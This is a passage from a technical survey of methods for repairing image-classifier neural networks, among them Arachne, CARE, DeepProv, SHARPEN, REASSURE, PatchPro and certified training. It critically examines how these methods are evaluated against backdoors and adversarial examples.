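A linear program for repair treats every weight in a layer as equally open to change. Programmers narrow their search for bugs through fault localisation, in which they compare failed runs with successful ones, find the lines of code most closely tied to the failures, and edit only those. Several research groups have applied the same idea to networks. They score each neuron or weight by its part in the errors and adjust only those with the highest scores. This makes the search smaller and should preserve more of the network's other behaviour, provided that the errors come from a few places.

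### Arachne, step by step

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced a repair tool, Arachne. It takes one or a few misclassified images and 200 correctly classified ones, and changes only weights that feed the output layer, because Sohn and colleagues expected changes to earlier layers to disturb more of the network's behaviour.

Arachne uses two scores to estimate how much each weight wᵢⱼ is responsible for the errors. The first is the gradient of the loss on the misclassified images. The second is the forward impact, oᵢwᵢⱼ, which is the weight's contribution to the score of class j, where oᵢ is the output of the neuron that the weight comes from. Arachne keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each misclassified image, and then drops any weight that scores lower than another on both measures. Suppose four weights have gradients of 0.9,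 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and impacts of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The third weight scores lower than the second on both, so Arachne drops the third and keeps the rest. In tests with five misclassified images, about five weights remained on average.

Arachne then looks for new values with particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 "particles" is a list x of candidate values for the chosen weights. The starting values come from a bell curve fitted to the existing weights in that layer. At every iteration each particle moves:

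v ← χ(v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)), then x ← x + v.

Here v is the particle's velocity, p is the best list that this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, r₁ and r₂ are random multipliers, and χ is a constant that damps the movement. The search stops after 100 iterations, or after ten without improvement. "Best" means the highest value of

(N_fixed + 1) / (L_wrong + 1) + (N_kept + 1) / (L_right + 1),

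where N_fixed counts the misclassified images now labelled correctly, N_kept counts the 200 other images that are still correct, and the two L terms are the losses on those groups.

This formula is conservative. If Arachne corrects a single image and the loss on that image falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the first term rises from 0.4 to 1.33. But if the loss on the 200 other images rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the second term falls from 182.7 to 181.1, even though every label stays correct. The total falls, so the search ranks this correction below leaving the error in place.

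Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They first used networks that they had stopped training early, and tried to correct one misclassified training image per run. Arachne succeeded in 20% of the runs on clothes, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. When they picked the weights to adjust at random, no run succeeded.

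Correcting some images made the network misclassify others. In a repair aimed at cats that the CIFAR-10 network labelled as dogs, Arachne corrected 106 test images on average and caused errors on 98 others that had been correct, about half of them dogs. Further training on the same images corrected 549 and caused 452 new errors. On a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, Arachne corrected 15 of 20 images one after another, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct labels. Sohn and colleagues recommend such patches only as a stopgap until someone can retrain the network properly.

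All of these were ordinary errors. Sohn and colleagues didn't test adversarial examples, so there was no attack to recompute after the repair.

### CARE and NNrepair

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a class score includes ReLU(h − 1), where h is the output of some neuron. At h = 0.5, the gradient with respect to h is zero, so the neuron appears to have no effect on the score, but setting h to 3 would add 2 to it.

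CARE, the tool that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) present in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, measures a neuron's causal effect instead. It holds the neuron at a fixed value β regardless of the input, runs the network on many inputs, and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

E[y | do(h = β)].

The "do" means that the tester sets the value rather than just observing it. CARE repeats this for the hidden neurons, selects the top 10%, and adjusts their weights using particle swarm optimisation with 20 particles, which minimises a weighted sum of the rate of unwanted behaviour and the error rate on ordinary inputs. In convolutional networks, Sun, Sun and colleagues applied CARE only to the fully connected layers.

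Their image experiments tested backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that any image carrying a certain mark gets a label of the attacker's choice. The mark was a white 4 × 4 pixel square. On three convolutional networks, for traffic signs, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, CARE cut the share of marked images that received the attacker's label from over 98% to under 1%. Adjusting the same number of random neurons reduced it by 6.4% on average, and adjusting every weight for the same length of time reduced it by 36.2%.

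These controls are good evidence that a backdoor is located in particular neurons, but other faults may not be. When Sun, Sun and colleagues used CARE to reduce bias in networks that predict income or credit, adjusting randomly chosen neurons removed at least as much bias on average, though it reduced accuracy much more. The "adversarial inputs" in their paper are images with the backdoor mark, so the paper doesn't report results on adversarial examples or test the repaired networks with a new attack.

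NNrepair (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses a map of neuron activations to find suspect neurons in a single layer. A constraint solver then computes new weights, much as in repair by linear programming. Sun, Sun and colleagues compared it with CARE on backdoored convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. NNrepair lowered the backdoor's success by 19.3% and accuracy by 5.9%, while CARE lowered them by 99.9% and 1.5%. They suggest that a fault can span several layers, which a single-layer repair would miss. But they developed CARE themselves, and they tested neither adversarial examples nor a new attack on the repaired networks.

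### DeepProv

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial examples. For each image, the tool records a graph showing which neurons were active, how strongly, and which weights connected them. It then compares how often each neuron is active, and its average value, between the graphs for clean images and those for adversarial ones. A second network, trained to tell the two kinds of graph apart, gives each neuron another blame score based on how much it contributed to that network's decision.

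DeepProv changes neurons' outputs while the network is running and leaves the weights unchanged. If a neuron is active only on adversarial images, DeepProv sets its output to zero. It moves the outputs of other suspicious neurons towards their typical values on clean images. For example, if a neuron's output is usually 2.0 on clean images and 3.0 on adversarial ones, DeepProv might replace an output of 2.8 with 2.0. It tests each change and keeps those that gain more accuracy under attack than they lose on clean images.

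The table shows the main results. In each row, the repair was designed for that row's attack. "PGD, new loss" is the version of PGD from AutoAttack that uses the difference of logits ratio.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 0 only | FGSM | 5.3% → 63.7% | 97.7% → 97.5% |
| MNIST, all layers | FGSM | 5.3% → 73.1% | 97.7% → 97.1% |
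| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | FGSM | 11.8% → 40.3% | 81.5% → 80.8% |
| | PGD | 4.0% → 36.3% | 81.5% → 80.2% |
| | PGD, new loss | 2.5% → 20.5% | 81.5% → 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM | 11.1% → 64.7% | 87.9% → 84.5% |
| | PGD | 7.2% → 63.3% | 87.9% → 84.7% |
| | PGD, new loss | 3.0% → 26.3% | 87.9% → 85.5% |

The strong result in the first row does not show that faulty neurons were found and repaired, because layer 0 of the MNIST network, which is fully connected and has no convolutions, contains no neurons in the usual sense. Layer 0 is the list of 784 pixel values, before the network applies any weights. The repair therefore altered the image, for instance by blanking pixels that never hold ink in clean digits. An attacker who knew this could avoid changing those pixels. When Ben Hmida and colleagues changed only the first hidden layer, accuracy under FGSM reached just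 10.8%, and when they changed only the second, it reached 9.0%.

The ResNet-18 results depend on an added detector that flags images as adversarial, so that DeepProv changes the network's activity only on those images. An attacker could try to fool the detector as well.

Ben Hmida and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the attacks against the repaired networks. If they reused the old examples, the table measures generalisation rather than robustness. Even a fresh attack could be misleading, because a neuron whose output DeepProv has replaced with a constant has a gradient of zero, which can make PGD fail even when the network isn't robust.

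The perturbation budgets are also unclear. Ben Hmida and colleagues give only an upper limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the unrepaired network kept 40.6% accuracy under PGD with the new loss but only 5.3% under FGSM. With equal budgets, a well-run multi-step attack like PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack like FGSM, so either the budgets differed or PGD worked badly.

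Repairs for one attack sometimes gave little protection against another, which matters because an attacker can choose an attack the repair didn't cover. After a repair designed for Square Attack, the MNIST network had 58.3% accuracy under that attack but 9.0% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 repaired for Square Attack had 11.3% accuracy under FGSM, almost the same as before the repair.

### Blame by Shapley values

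Neurons work in combination, so it is hard to determine how much each one contributes to an error. Suppose neuron A alone raises the score for a wrong class by 1, neuron B alone also raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 4. A adds 1 if it is included first and 3 if it is included second, so its average contribution is 2, and the same holds for B. This average over all orders is called the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a large network.

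*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs one backward pass through the network. The paper's tool, SHARPEN, ranks the layers by their responsibility for the errors, then ranks the neurons or convolution filters within the worst layers. For a backdoor, a neuron's score is the absolute difference between its contributions in the tampered network and the clean one. Adversarial examples involve no tampered network, so SHARPEN compares adversarial inputs with benign ones instead, but the paper defines the score explicitly only for backdoors.

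SHARPEN searches for new weights with CMA-ES, which draws candidate changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and shifts and stretches the distribution towards the better ones. In this way, the search learns which weights should change together. It favours candidates that lower the attack's success, preserve clean accuracy, make the network's activity on faulty inputs resemble its activity on benign ones, and keep the weight changes small.

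SHARPEN cut the success of backdoor attacks by an average of 98.7% on VGG13, a network trained on CIFAR-10. CARE did nearly as well there, but on VGG16 with full-size ImageNet pictures, it took more than nine hours to locate neurons and then lowered the success of three backdoors by less than 2% each.

Sun, Chen and colleagues generated adversarial examples using FGSM with perturbation limits of 0.01 and 0.05 and one target label per data set ("airplane" for CIFAR-10 and a 20 km/h limit for traffic signs). The table shows approximate rates calculated from their relative changes. PIAT is a form of adversarial training, and APRNN is the linear-programming tool that leaves a network's architecture unchanged.

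| Method | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, attack success | Traffic signs, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.0% | 88% | 70.0% | 99% |
| SHARPEN | 4.0% | 87% | 0.1% | 99% |
| CARE | 7.9% | 86% | 2.7% | 97% |
| APRNN | 25.1% | 87% | 2.3% | 65% |
| PIAT | 14.1% | 88% | 18.6% | 96% |

"Attack success" here is the share of adversarial examples that receive the target label. If the repaired network labels an altered ship "truck" instead of "airplane", the attack counts as defeated even though the label is still wrong. A repair that made the network less likely to output "airplane" would score well on this measure.

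The test also favours methods that repair known examples. Sun, Chen and colleagues collected successful adversarial examples and divided them into a repair set and a test set. They don't describe any new attack on the repaired network. Adversarial training is designed to make a network withstand such attacks, so its third place on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that it protects less than SHARPEN or CARE.

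### Do adversarial errors have a location?

A control experiment with SHARPEN provides the best evidence that the errors can be traced to particular neurons. On the CIFAR-10 network, adjusting the neurons with the highest blame scores lowered the attack's success by 95%. Adjusting the same number of neurons lowered it by 0.48% when they were chosen at random and by 0.66% when they had the lowest scores. In DeepProv, Ben Hmida and colleagues report that switching off a single node sometimes improved robustness by 20%, but this is weaker evidence because their nodes include input pixels.

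The linear account of adversarial examples predicts, by contrast, that the error is spread across many weights. In the earlier example of a classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, an attack at 8/255 raised the score by 0.96. Setting any 20 weights to zero would reduce this by about 0.006. An engineer would have to remove half the weights to halve the effect, because each contributes equally. Sun, Sun and colleagues concede that a wrong decision "could easily be the collective result of all neurons", although they doubt that modifying all of them would help. Sohn and colleagues question whether the word "fault" fits, since nobody wrote the mistake into the network.

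Both sides can be partly right, because an error can sometimes be corrected somewhere other than where it arises. The effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes may pass through a few neurons that strongly affect the "airplane" score. Adjusting those neurons would stop the known adversarial examples, but the network would still be sensitive to small pixel changes, so a new attack could produce the same label through other neurons or target a different label. An attacker using a backdoor doesn't have these options, because the backdoor relies on one mark that training tied to one label. Success against backdoors is therefore poor evidence that the same repair would work against adversarial examples.

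DeepProv's results for separate layers fit this interpretation. On ResNet-18, changing any one of four successive layers raised accuracy under FGSM from 11% to between 21% and 58%. The disturbance passes through all of these layers, so resetting the activity in any of them can undo part of it. The most effective layer to change also differed between FGSM and PGD.

The search itself may produce some of the apparent locations of the responsible neurons. In the small CIFAR-10 network, a max pooling layer feeds a dropout layer, which sets random values to zero during training and normally passes everything through unchanged afterwards, so the two layers should hold identical values when the network classifies an image. Yet repairing the max pooling layer gave 16.9% accuracy under FGSM, while repairing the dropout layer gave 30.1%.

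A direct test would be to repair the top-ranked neurons, run a new attack on the repaired network, and rank the neurons again. If the new attack failed, or succeeded only through the same few neurons, adversarial errors would be localized enough to make repairing those neurons worthwhile. If it succeeded through different neurons each time, every repair would leave the network open to attack through others. Neither the DeepProv nor the SHARPEN paper reports such a test.

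## Can a repair cover every small change to an image?

Region repair has to correct the network's output for every input within the perturbation budget of an image, not just for a list of known adversarial examples. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the engineer needs either a finite set of points whose correct outputs guarantee correct outputs for all the others or a proof about the whole region.

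### Correcting the corners

A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and is linear within each one. A linear function on a polytope takes its smallest value at a corner. So if the correct class outscores every other class at every corner of one of these polytopes, it does so everywhere inside.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair method uses this fact. It divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear, collects the corners of those pieces as "key points", and uses linear programming to correct the network's output at those points. The method requires their decoupled network because changing the weights of an ordinary network could move the corners.

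Their small network −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) shows how this works. Suppose its output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Two linear pieces meet at x = 1, so the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The method counts x = 1 twice, once for each piece, because a decoupled network's output may jump there. Lowering the weight inside ReLU(x) from 1 to 0.8 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at these points. The output is linear between them, so it stays within the permitted range.

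### A hundred lines of fog

The foggy-digit repair described earlier used this method in one dimension, on 100 lines that each run from a clear MNIST digit to the same digit in fog. The fully connected network had three layers. The 100 lines produced 16,024 key points, or about 160 per line, so a typical line crossed about 80 linear pieces. Each key point required nine inequalities, one for each incorrect digit, so the linear program had about 144,000 inequalities.

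Finding the pieces took one second. The whole repair took 18 seconds when it changed the last layer and almost 11 minutes when it changed the layer before it, nearly all of it in the linear-programming solver. The slower repair had a lower drawdown, 2.4 points instead of 5.9, and both repairs raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by more than 40 points. Repairing either layer with just ten lines still raised that accuracy by more than 30 points.

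The repair must therefore have corrected something that foggy digits have in common. That is encouraging for repairing errors caused by fog, which looks much the same across pictures, but an attacker can choose a different change for every image.

### Why the method stops at two dimensions

The safety rule in Sotoudeh and Thakur's collision-avoidance repair covered a five-dimensional region, but their technique for finding linear pieces could handle only two dimensions on a network of this size. Theoretical results they cite suggest that the number of pieces grows roughly as mⁿ for m neurons and n dimensions. With 300 neurons, that is roughly 90,000 pieces for a two-dimensional slice and 2.4 trillion for the full region.

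They therefore picked ten two-dimensional slices at random from those that contained violations. The slices had over 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21 seconds. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices and broke none of the 5,466 correct answers they checked. The other 290 counterexamples remained, so proving the rule on ten slices did not prove it for the whole region.

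The ℓ∞ budget around a CIFAR-10 image is a box in 3,072 dimensions, which has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, corners. That would be the count if the network were linear throughout the box. In practice, the network divides the box into many pieces, each with its own corners, so the total is even higher.

When a network is linear on a box, verifiers don't have to check each corner of the box, because they can compute the smallest margin directly from the size of the weights. A repair method can use a similar shortcut, even though it has to choose the weights at the same time.

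### A patch for each linear piece

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, introduced REASSURE, a tool that repairs a whole linear piece without listing its corners. It keeps the original weights and adds a patch network, a small network whose output is added to the original scores. (An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, is something else entirely.)

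REASSURE starts from a misclassified input and finds the linear piece that contains it. Each ReLU contributes one inequality, which is satisfied by the inputs that keep that neuron on or off, as it is for the misclassified input. The network is linear inside the piece, so a linear correction p(x) = cx + d is enough. A linear program chooses c and d to make the largest correction as small as possible while ensuring that the corrected scores meet the specification everywhere in the piece.

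The program needs the largest value of c·x over the piece, although c is still unknown. Suppose that the piece consists of all x with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i. If some multipliers qᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy Σᵢ qᵢaᵢ = c, then

c·x = Σᵢ qᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≤ Σᵢ qᵢbᵢ

for every x in the piece. The best choice of multipliers makes this bound equal to the true maximum, a standard result called linear-programming duality. The unknown c and the multipliers never multiply each other, so the problem remains a linear program. It needs one multiplier per inequality. A box in 3,072 dimensions has 6,144 sides, so that many multipliers can replace the 10⁹²⁵ corners.

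A second component, the support network g, confines the correction to the piece. Its output is 1 inside and falls to 0 a short distance outside. The complete patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as the correction ever gets. If g = 1, then h equals p. If g = 0, both ReLUs are off and h is zero.

For example, −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) equals −x on the piece from 0 to 1. If the output there must stay between −0.8 and 0, adding the correction p(x) = 0.2x is enough. With a steepness setting of 10, the patch falls to zero by x = 1.1, and the output returns to −1. REASSURE's output can't jump at such a boundary, as a decoupled network's could. If the specification also covered inputs above 1, the next piece would need its own patch.

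Fu and Li proved several guarantees for ReLU networks:

- Soundness: the repaired network meets the specification on every piece that REASSURE patches.
- Completeness: REASSURE always finds a patch. This is plausible because a linear correction can cancel the network's output on the piece and put any acceptable answer in its place.
- Limited side effects: if the patch fades steeply enough, pieces that don't touch the patched one keep their outputs exactly, and neighbouring pieces that met the specification still do.
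- Efficiency: the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty pieces.

The experiments with REASSURE are consistent with the guarantee about side effects. When REASSURE relabelled the 100 watermark images from the study by Goldberger and colleagues, accuracy on MNIST stayed at 96.8%, while the earlier method had reduced it to about 5%. On a collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty pieces in 2.5 seconds and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, while the decoupled method reduced it to 85.6%.

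But patches can be large. The patch for one piece has on the order of one weight for each pair of an input and an inequality. The MNIST network that Fu and Li repaired had 784 inputs and 512 ReLUs, so a single patch could need about 400,000 weights, more than the network's 269,000 parameters. Removing redundant inequalities can shrink a patch, and on the collision-avoidance network this left about three of the original 125 inequalities per piece.

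For AlexNet on ten ImageNet classes, the patch was attached near the end of the network, where there are fewer numbers to handle. It corrected 50 misclassified photographs but lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%. A patch placed there is local only in the space of features. Two photographs that look quite different can produce similar features, so the patch may affect both.

### How much of a neighbourhood is one piece?

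REASSURE's guarantee applies to linear pieces, while an attacker's budget defines a box around an image. The box overlaps many pieces, since an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie in different ones, as discussed under linearity.

On MNIST, to the precision reported, the repair helped no digits beyond those it was given. Fu and Li took the misclassified digits from the 10,000 test images. Repairing 10, 20, 50 or 100 of them raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% or 99.0%. Correcting those digits and changing nothing else would give the same figures.

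Test digits are far apart, so this doesn't show what happens close to a repaired image. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested that on a small convolutional network for MNIST. They repaired the network with REASSURE, using between 50 and 200 adversarial examples, then tested it on ten other adversarial examples near each of the same digits, all found before the repair. The repaired network labelled about half of these correctly at ε = 0.05, 10% to 15% at ε = 0.1, and no more than 4% at ε = 0.3. At every ε tested, AutoAttack still fooled the network near every repaired digit.

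Covering a whole neighbourhood would require a patch for every faulty piece in it. REASSURE's running time grows polynomially with the number of pieces, but that number can double with each unstable neuron. In this test, REASSURE took about nine seconds per piece.

### A patch for each stored image

Chi and colleagues' tool, PatchPro, patches the box around an image instead of the linear pieces inside it. It stores the original image behind each known adversarial example. For each new input, an indicator checks whether every pixel value is within ε of the corresponding pixel in a stored image. If so, PatchPro adds the output of that image's patch network to the original network's scores. The patch is normally a single linear layer, and the original weights don't change.

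PatchPro trains each patch using linear bounds from the verifier DeepPoly, which limit how much each wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's. The training loss takes each bound's largest value over the box and adds up the positive ones. A loss of zero proves that no wrong class can outscore the correct one anywhere in the box.

Chi and colleagues work through an example with two inputs and two classes. The image is (−0.7, 1), the budget is 0.5 and the second class is correct. With the initial patch, DeepPoly's bound on how far the first class leads is

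0.7x₁ + 0.14x₂ + 1.08,

which reaches 1.15 at the corner (−0.2, 1.5). One training step changes the bound to

0.94x₁ − 1.66x₂ + 1.08.

At the old corner this is well below zero, but at (−0.2, 0.5) it is still 0.06, so the proof fails. PatchPro then cuts the box in half along x₁. DeepPoly's bounds are tighter on the smaller boxes, so the proof succeeds with the same patch.

DeepPoly becomes too slow and imprecise on large convolutional networks, so for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, PatchPro attaches its patches near the output and trains them on a box of feature values. To find that box, it attacks the stored image many times with PGD and FGSM and records the range of each feature. If no attack pushes a feature above 3.0, the box ends at 3.0 for that feature, although an untried change to the image might push it to 3.1. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that these repairs have no provable guarantee,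 but the summary of their work describes provable repair in all cases "across multiple high-dimensional datasets". Among their image experiments, that can be true only of MNIST.

### The comparison with other methods

The table shows results for 200 listed adversarial examples, with ε = 0.1 for the convolutional MNIST network and ε = 8/255 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. "Nearby examples" are other old adversarial examples made from the listed images. The two AutoAttack columns show accuracy under new attacks, first on the listed images and then on the test set. ART is an earlier tool that retrains the network's own weights to lower a verifier's bound.

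| Network | Method | Efficacy | Nearby examples | Drawdown | AutoAttack, listed images | AutoAttack, test images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CARE | 0.0% | 21.8% | 2.8 points | 0.5% | 8.2% | 8 s |
| | Decoupled network | 100% | 73.2% | 2.2 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 s |
| | APRNN | 100% | 46.1% | 0.3 points | 0.5% | 9.2% | 179 s |
| | REASSURE | 100% | 13.0% | 0.0 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,801 s |
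| | TRADES | 91.5% | 96.5% | 0.4 points | 62.0% | 53.3% | 18 s |
| | ART | 20.0% | 20.0% | 88.5 points | 11.0% | 9.8% | 1,108 s |
| | PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points | 100% | 98.2% | 75 s |
| CIFAR-10 | CARE | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96 s |
| | Decoupled network | 100% | 61.4% | 50.2 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5,127 s |
| | APRNN | 100% | 68.2% | 61.9 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 492 s |
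| | TRADES | 93.5% | 95.0% | 11.5 points | 0.0% | 3.2% | 187 s |
| | PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points | 100% | 93.4% | 950 s |

The two linear-programming methods corrected every listed example on CIFAR-10 and most of the nearby ones, yet AutoAttack fooled both repaired networks on every image. Correcting 200 adversarial examples also reduced VGG19's accuracy by about half, whereas the decoupled method's drawdown on SqueezeNet had been at most 5.3 points. ResNet-18's drawdown was smaller than VGG19's, at 12.2 points with the decoupled method and 7.6 with APRNN.

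The TRADES rows are weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Zhang and colleagues reached 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, compared with 3.2% here. Training time in this comparison rose with the number of listed examples, from about one minute for 50 to 13 minutes for 1,000, so Chi and colleagues probably trained on the listed images alone. If so, the test measures TRADES when it is trained on 200 images instead of the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 provides.

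Some of the REASSURE figures are also doubtful. At ε = 0.05, the same MNIST network had about 70% robust accuracy on the test images after repair with CARE or APRNN, but 0.0% after repair with REASSURE. REASSURE hardly changes a network outside the patched pieces, so its result should have been close to the unrepaired network's, which the other two results suggest was around 70%. On the collision-avoidance networks, Chi and colleagues found that REASSURE changed 85.1% of the answers on a separate set of test inputs, which is hard to reconcile with REASSURE's theorems or with the tiny side effects that Fu and Li measured.

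On Tiny ImageNet, the comparison included only CARE, TRADES and PatchPro. With 1,000 listed examples at 4/255 on ResNet-152, TRADES protected 98.5% of the listed images but lowered clean accuracy by 63.6 points. PatchPro protected all of them without lowering clean accuracy and took 73 minutes.

### A table of labels would pass the same test

A much simpler program could match PatchPro's seemingly perfect results on the listed images. It stores each listed image with its correct label. If a new input lies within ε of a stored image, the program returns the stored label, and otherwise it runs the original network. This program has 100% efficacy and labels every nearby example correctly, and no attack within the budget can change its answer near a listed image. The drawdown is zero unless a stored image lies within ε of a test image with another label.

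The program needs no training or verifier. Its guarantee follows from its definition and holds for a network of any size, including the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks for which PatchPro provides no proof. Checking a CIFAR-10 input against 1,000 stored images takes about three million comparisons of pixel values, far less computation than running VGG19. PatchPro's indicator already makes these comparisons, and once it finds the matching stored image, the correct label is known without the patch.

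Chi and colleagues found further evidence of this when they replaced the separate patches with one patch for all the listed images, so that the indicator no longer selected which patch to apply. On CIFAR-10, efficacy fell from 100% to between 8% and 18%, and AutoAttack succeeded near at least 92% of the listed images. Most of PatchPro's success therefore depends on selecting the right patch.

The same objection applies to any region repair that tests only the regions it was given. It doesn't apply to the fog repair, because a table of 100 stored lines would not have helped with the 10,000 other foggy digits. PatchPro's value likewise depends on how it handles images it has not stored.

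### Which patch does an unlisted image get?

The results in the last column of the table seem to favour PatchPro, but each network's robust accuracy on the test images is exactly the same as its clean accuracy. AutoAttack apparently failed on every test image that these networks labelled correctly. VGG19 had a robust accuracy of 93.4%, about 20 points above the best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, and ResNet-18 had 88.3%. Neither figure changed when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, or when the number of listed images rose from 50 to 1,000. The Tiny ImageNet networks had 64.4% and 68.2%.

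This follows from how PatchPro handles an image that is not near any stored one. The original network labels the image, and PatchPro adds all the patches whose stored images have that label. It then uses the same patches for every later input within ε of this image. Suppose a clean picture of a cat arrives first. The original network labels it "cat", so PatchPro selects the cat patches. An altered copy within ε that the original network would label "dog" then gets the cat patches too, and they push the answer back to "cat".

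The test therefore gives PatchPro the original network's prediction on the clean image before the attack begins. AutoAttack can alter the pixels but not the choice of patches. A program that stored the network's first prediction and returned it for every input within ε would also have scored exactly 93.4% and 88.3%. The patches themselves still affect the score. The small ones enforced the stored label every time, but when Chi and colleagues tried larger ones, with three hidden layers, ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell as low as 60.0%.

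A real attacker would send only the altered cat. The original network would label it "dog", and PatchPro would add the dog patches, which would reinforce the mistake. Robust accuracy on unlisted images would probably be close to the unrepaired network's. Measuring it would require running AutoAttack against the whole system, with the patches chosen again for each altered image.

Chi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest using a separate method to detect adversarial examples and recover the correct label before choosing the patches, but the repair then relies on the detector to resist the attack. They also tested VGG19 in the reverse order, with adversarial versions of the test images first and the clean images second. Accuracy on the clean images dropped significantly, because each one fell within the region of an altered copy and got the patches for the wrong label.

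They describe this order of events as rare, but the favourable order, in which PatchPro sees the clean image before an attacker's altered version, is also rare in ordinary use. Two photographs of the same cat, taken a moment apart, will almost always differ by more than 8/255 in some pixel value, so PatchPro would seldom have seen the exact picture that an attacker alters. Its stored regions and remembered answers protect copies of particular image files. That could be useful where the same files keep coming back, such as on a website that checks uploads against known pictures, but a camera on a car produces new images all the time.

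## Can a network be built so that its robustness is provable?

An engineer can train a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness on as many images as possible, rather than correcting faults one by one. If an image has a proof, no attack within the budget can change its label, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. However, this training produces a new set of weights and usually makes clean accuracy much lower.

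### Turning bounds into a training loss

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point that an attack finds, but the attack may miss a worse one. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole budget. Most methods start from interval bounds, which give a lower bound bⱼ on the margin over each wrong class j. The training loss is

L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−bⱼ)).

This is the cross-entropy loss for the smallest margins that the bounds allow, so the true worst-case loss can't exceed it. If every bⱼ is positive, the network is provably robust at that image.

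The margin used earlier to compare verifiers, m = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, shows how this loss changes the weights. The true minimum is 0.5, which corresponds to a loss of 0.47. Interval bounds prove only that m ≥ −0.5, so the certified loss is 0.97. Training lowers the certified loss by shrinking the weight on ReLU(x). When that weight has fallen from 1 to 0.4, the interval bound is 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The network already had no adversarial example, and training changed it only so that interval bounds could prove it robust. Many such changes restrict what a network can compute, which helps explain the drop in clean accuracy.

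In deep networks, the bounds can grow so fast that the numbers overflow before the computer calculates the loss, as Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) point out in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. Training therefore usually starts with a perturbation budget of zero and raises it gradually. Early systems for provable training handled at most two convolution layers, while Mirman and colleagues trained a ResNet-34. They added steps to the analysis that track shared inputs in some places and discard this information elsewhere to save time.

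### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks trained with linear relaxation have generally done worse than those trained with intervals, even though linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for certified training, cite two explanations from earlier research: the tighter losses are less smooth, and they can jump when the weights change slightly.

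A jump can arise even in a single neuron. Suppose its input z lies between −1 and u. A common rule bounds the ReLU from below by the line αz, with α = 0 if u is less than 1 and α = 1 if u is greater. At u = 0.99, this gives ReLU(z) ≥ 0, but at u = 1.01 it gives only ReLU(z) ≥ −1. A tiny change in one weight can therefore move the bound by 1, and the gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump. The interval bound is 0 in both cases. Such jumps are tolerable in verification, where the weights are fixed, but they are a problem for training, which depends on gradients.

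Training also changes how loose the intervals are. Networks trained purely on interval bounds end up with weights that make those bounds nearly exact. Mao and colleagues found that this constraint can be too strong. At small perturbation budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, though the pattern was less clear at larger budgets.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

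Newer methods relax the constraint by combining interval bounds with attacks. SABR runs PGD to find a high-loss point within the budget, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that point instead of the full box. In the example above, the worst point is x = −1. Over a small box from −1 to −0.8, ReLU(x) is always zero, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.5, the true minimum. SABR would therefore constrain the weight of ReLU(x) much less than training on the full box would.

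MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

L = (1 − τ) · L_attack + τ · L_interval.

With an attack loss of 0.47, an interval loss of 0.97 and τ = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.52. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. Changing the size of SABR's box has a similar effect.

Neither loss is a true upper bound, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier tries to prove robustness for each image. This works because the interval term still makes the network easier to verify. Mao and colleagues reported that, on MNIST, networks trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as adversarially trained ones, which leaves a verifier far fewer cases to check.

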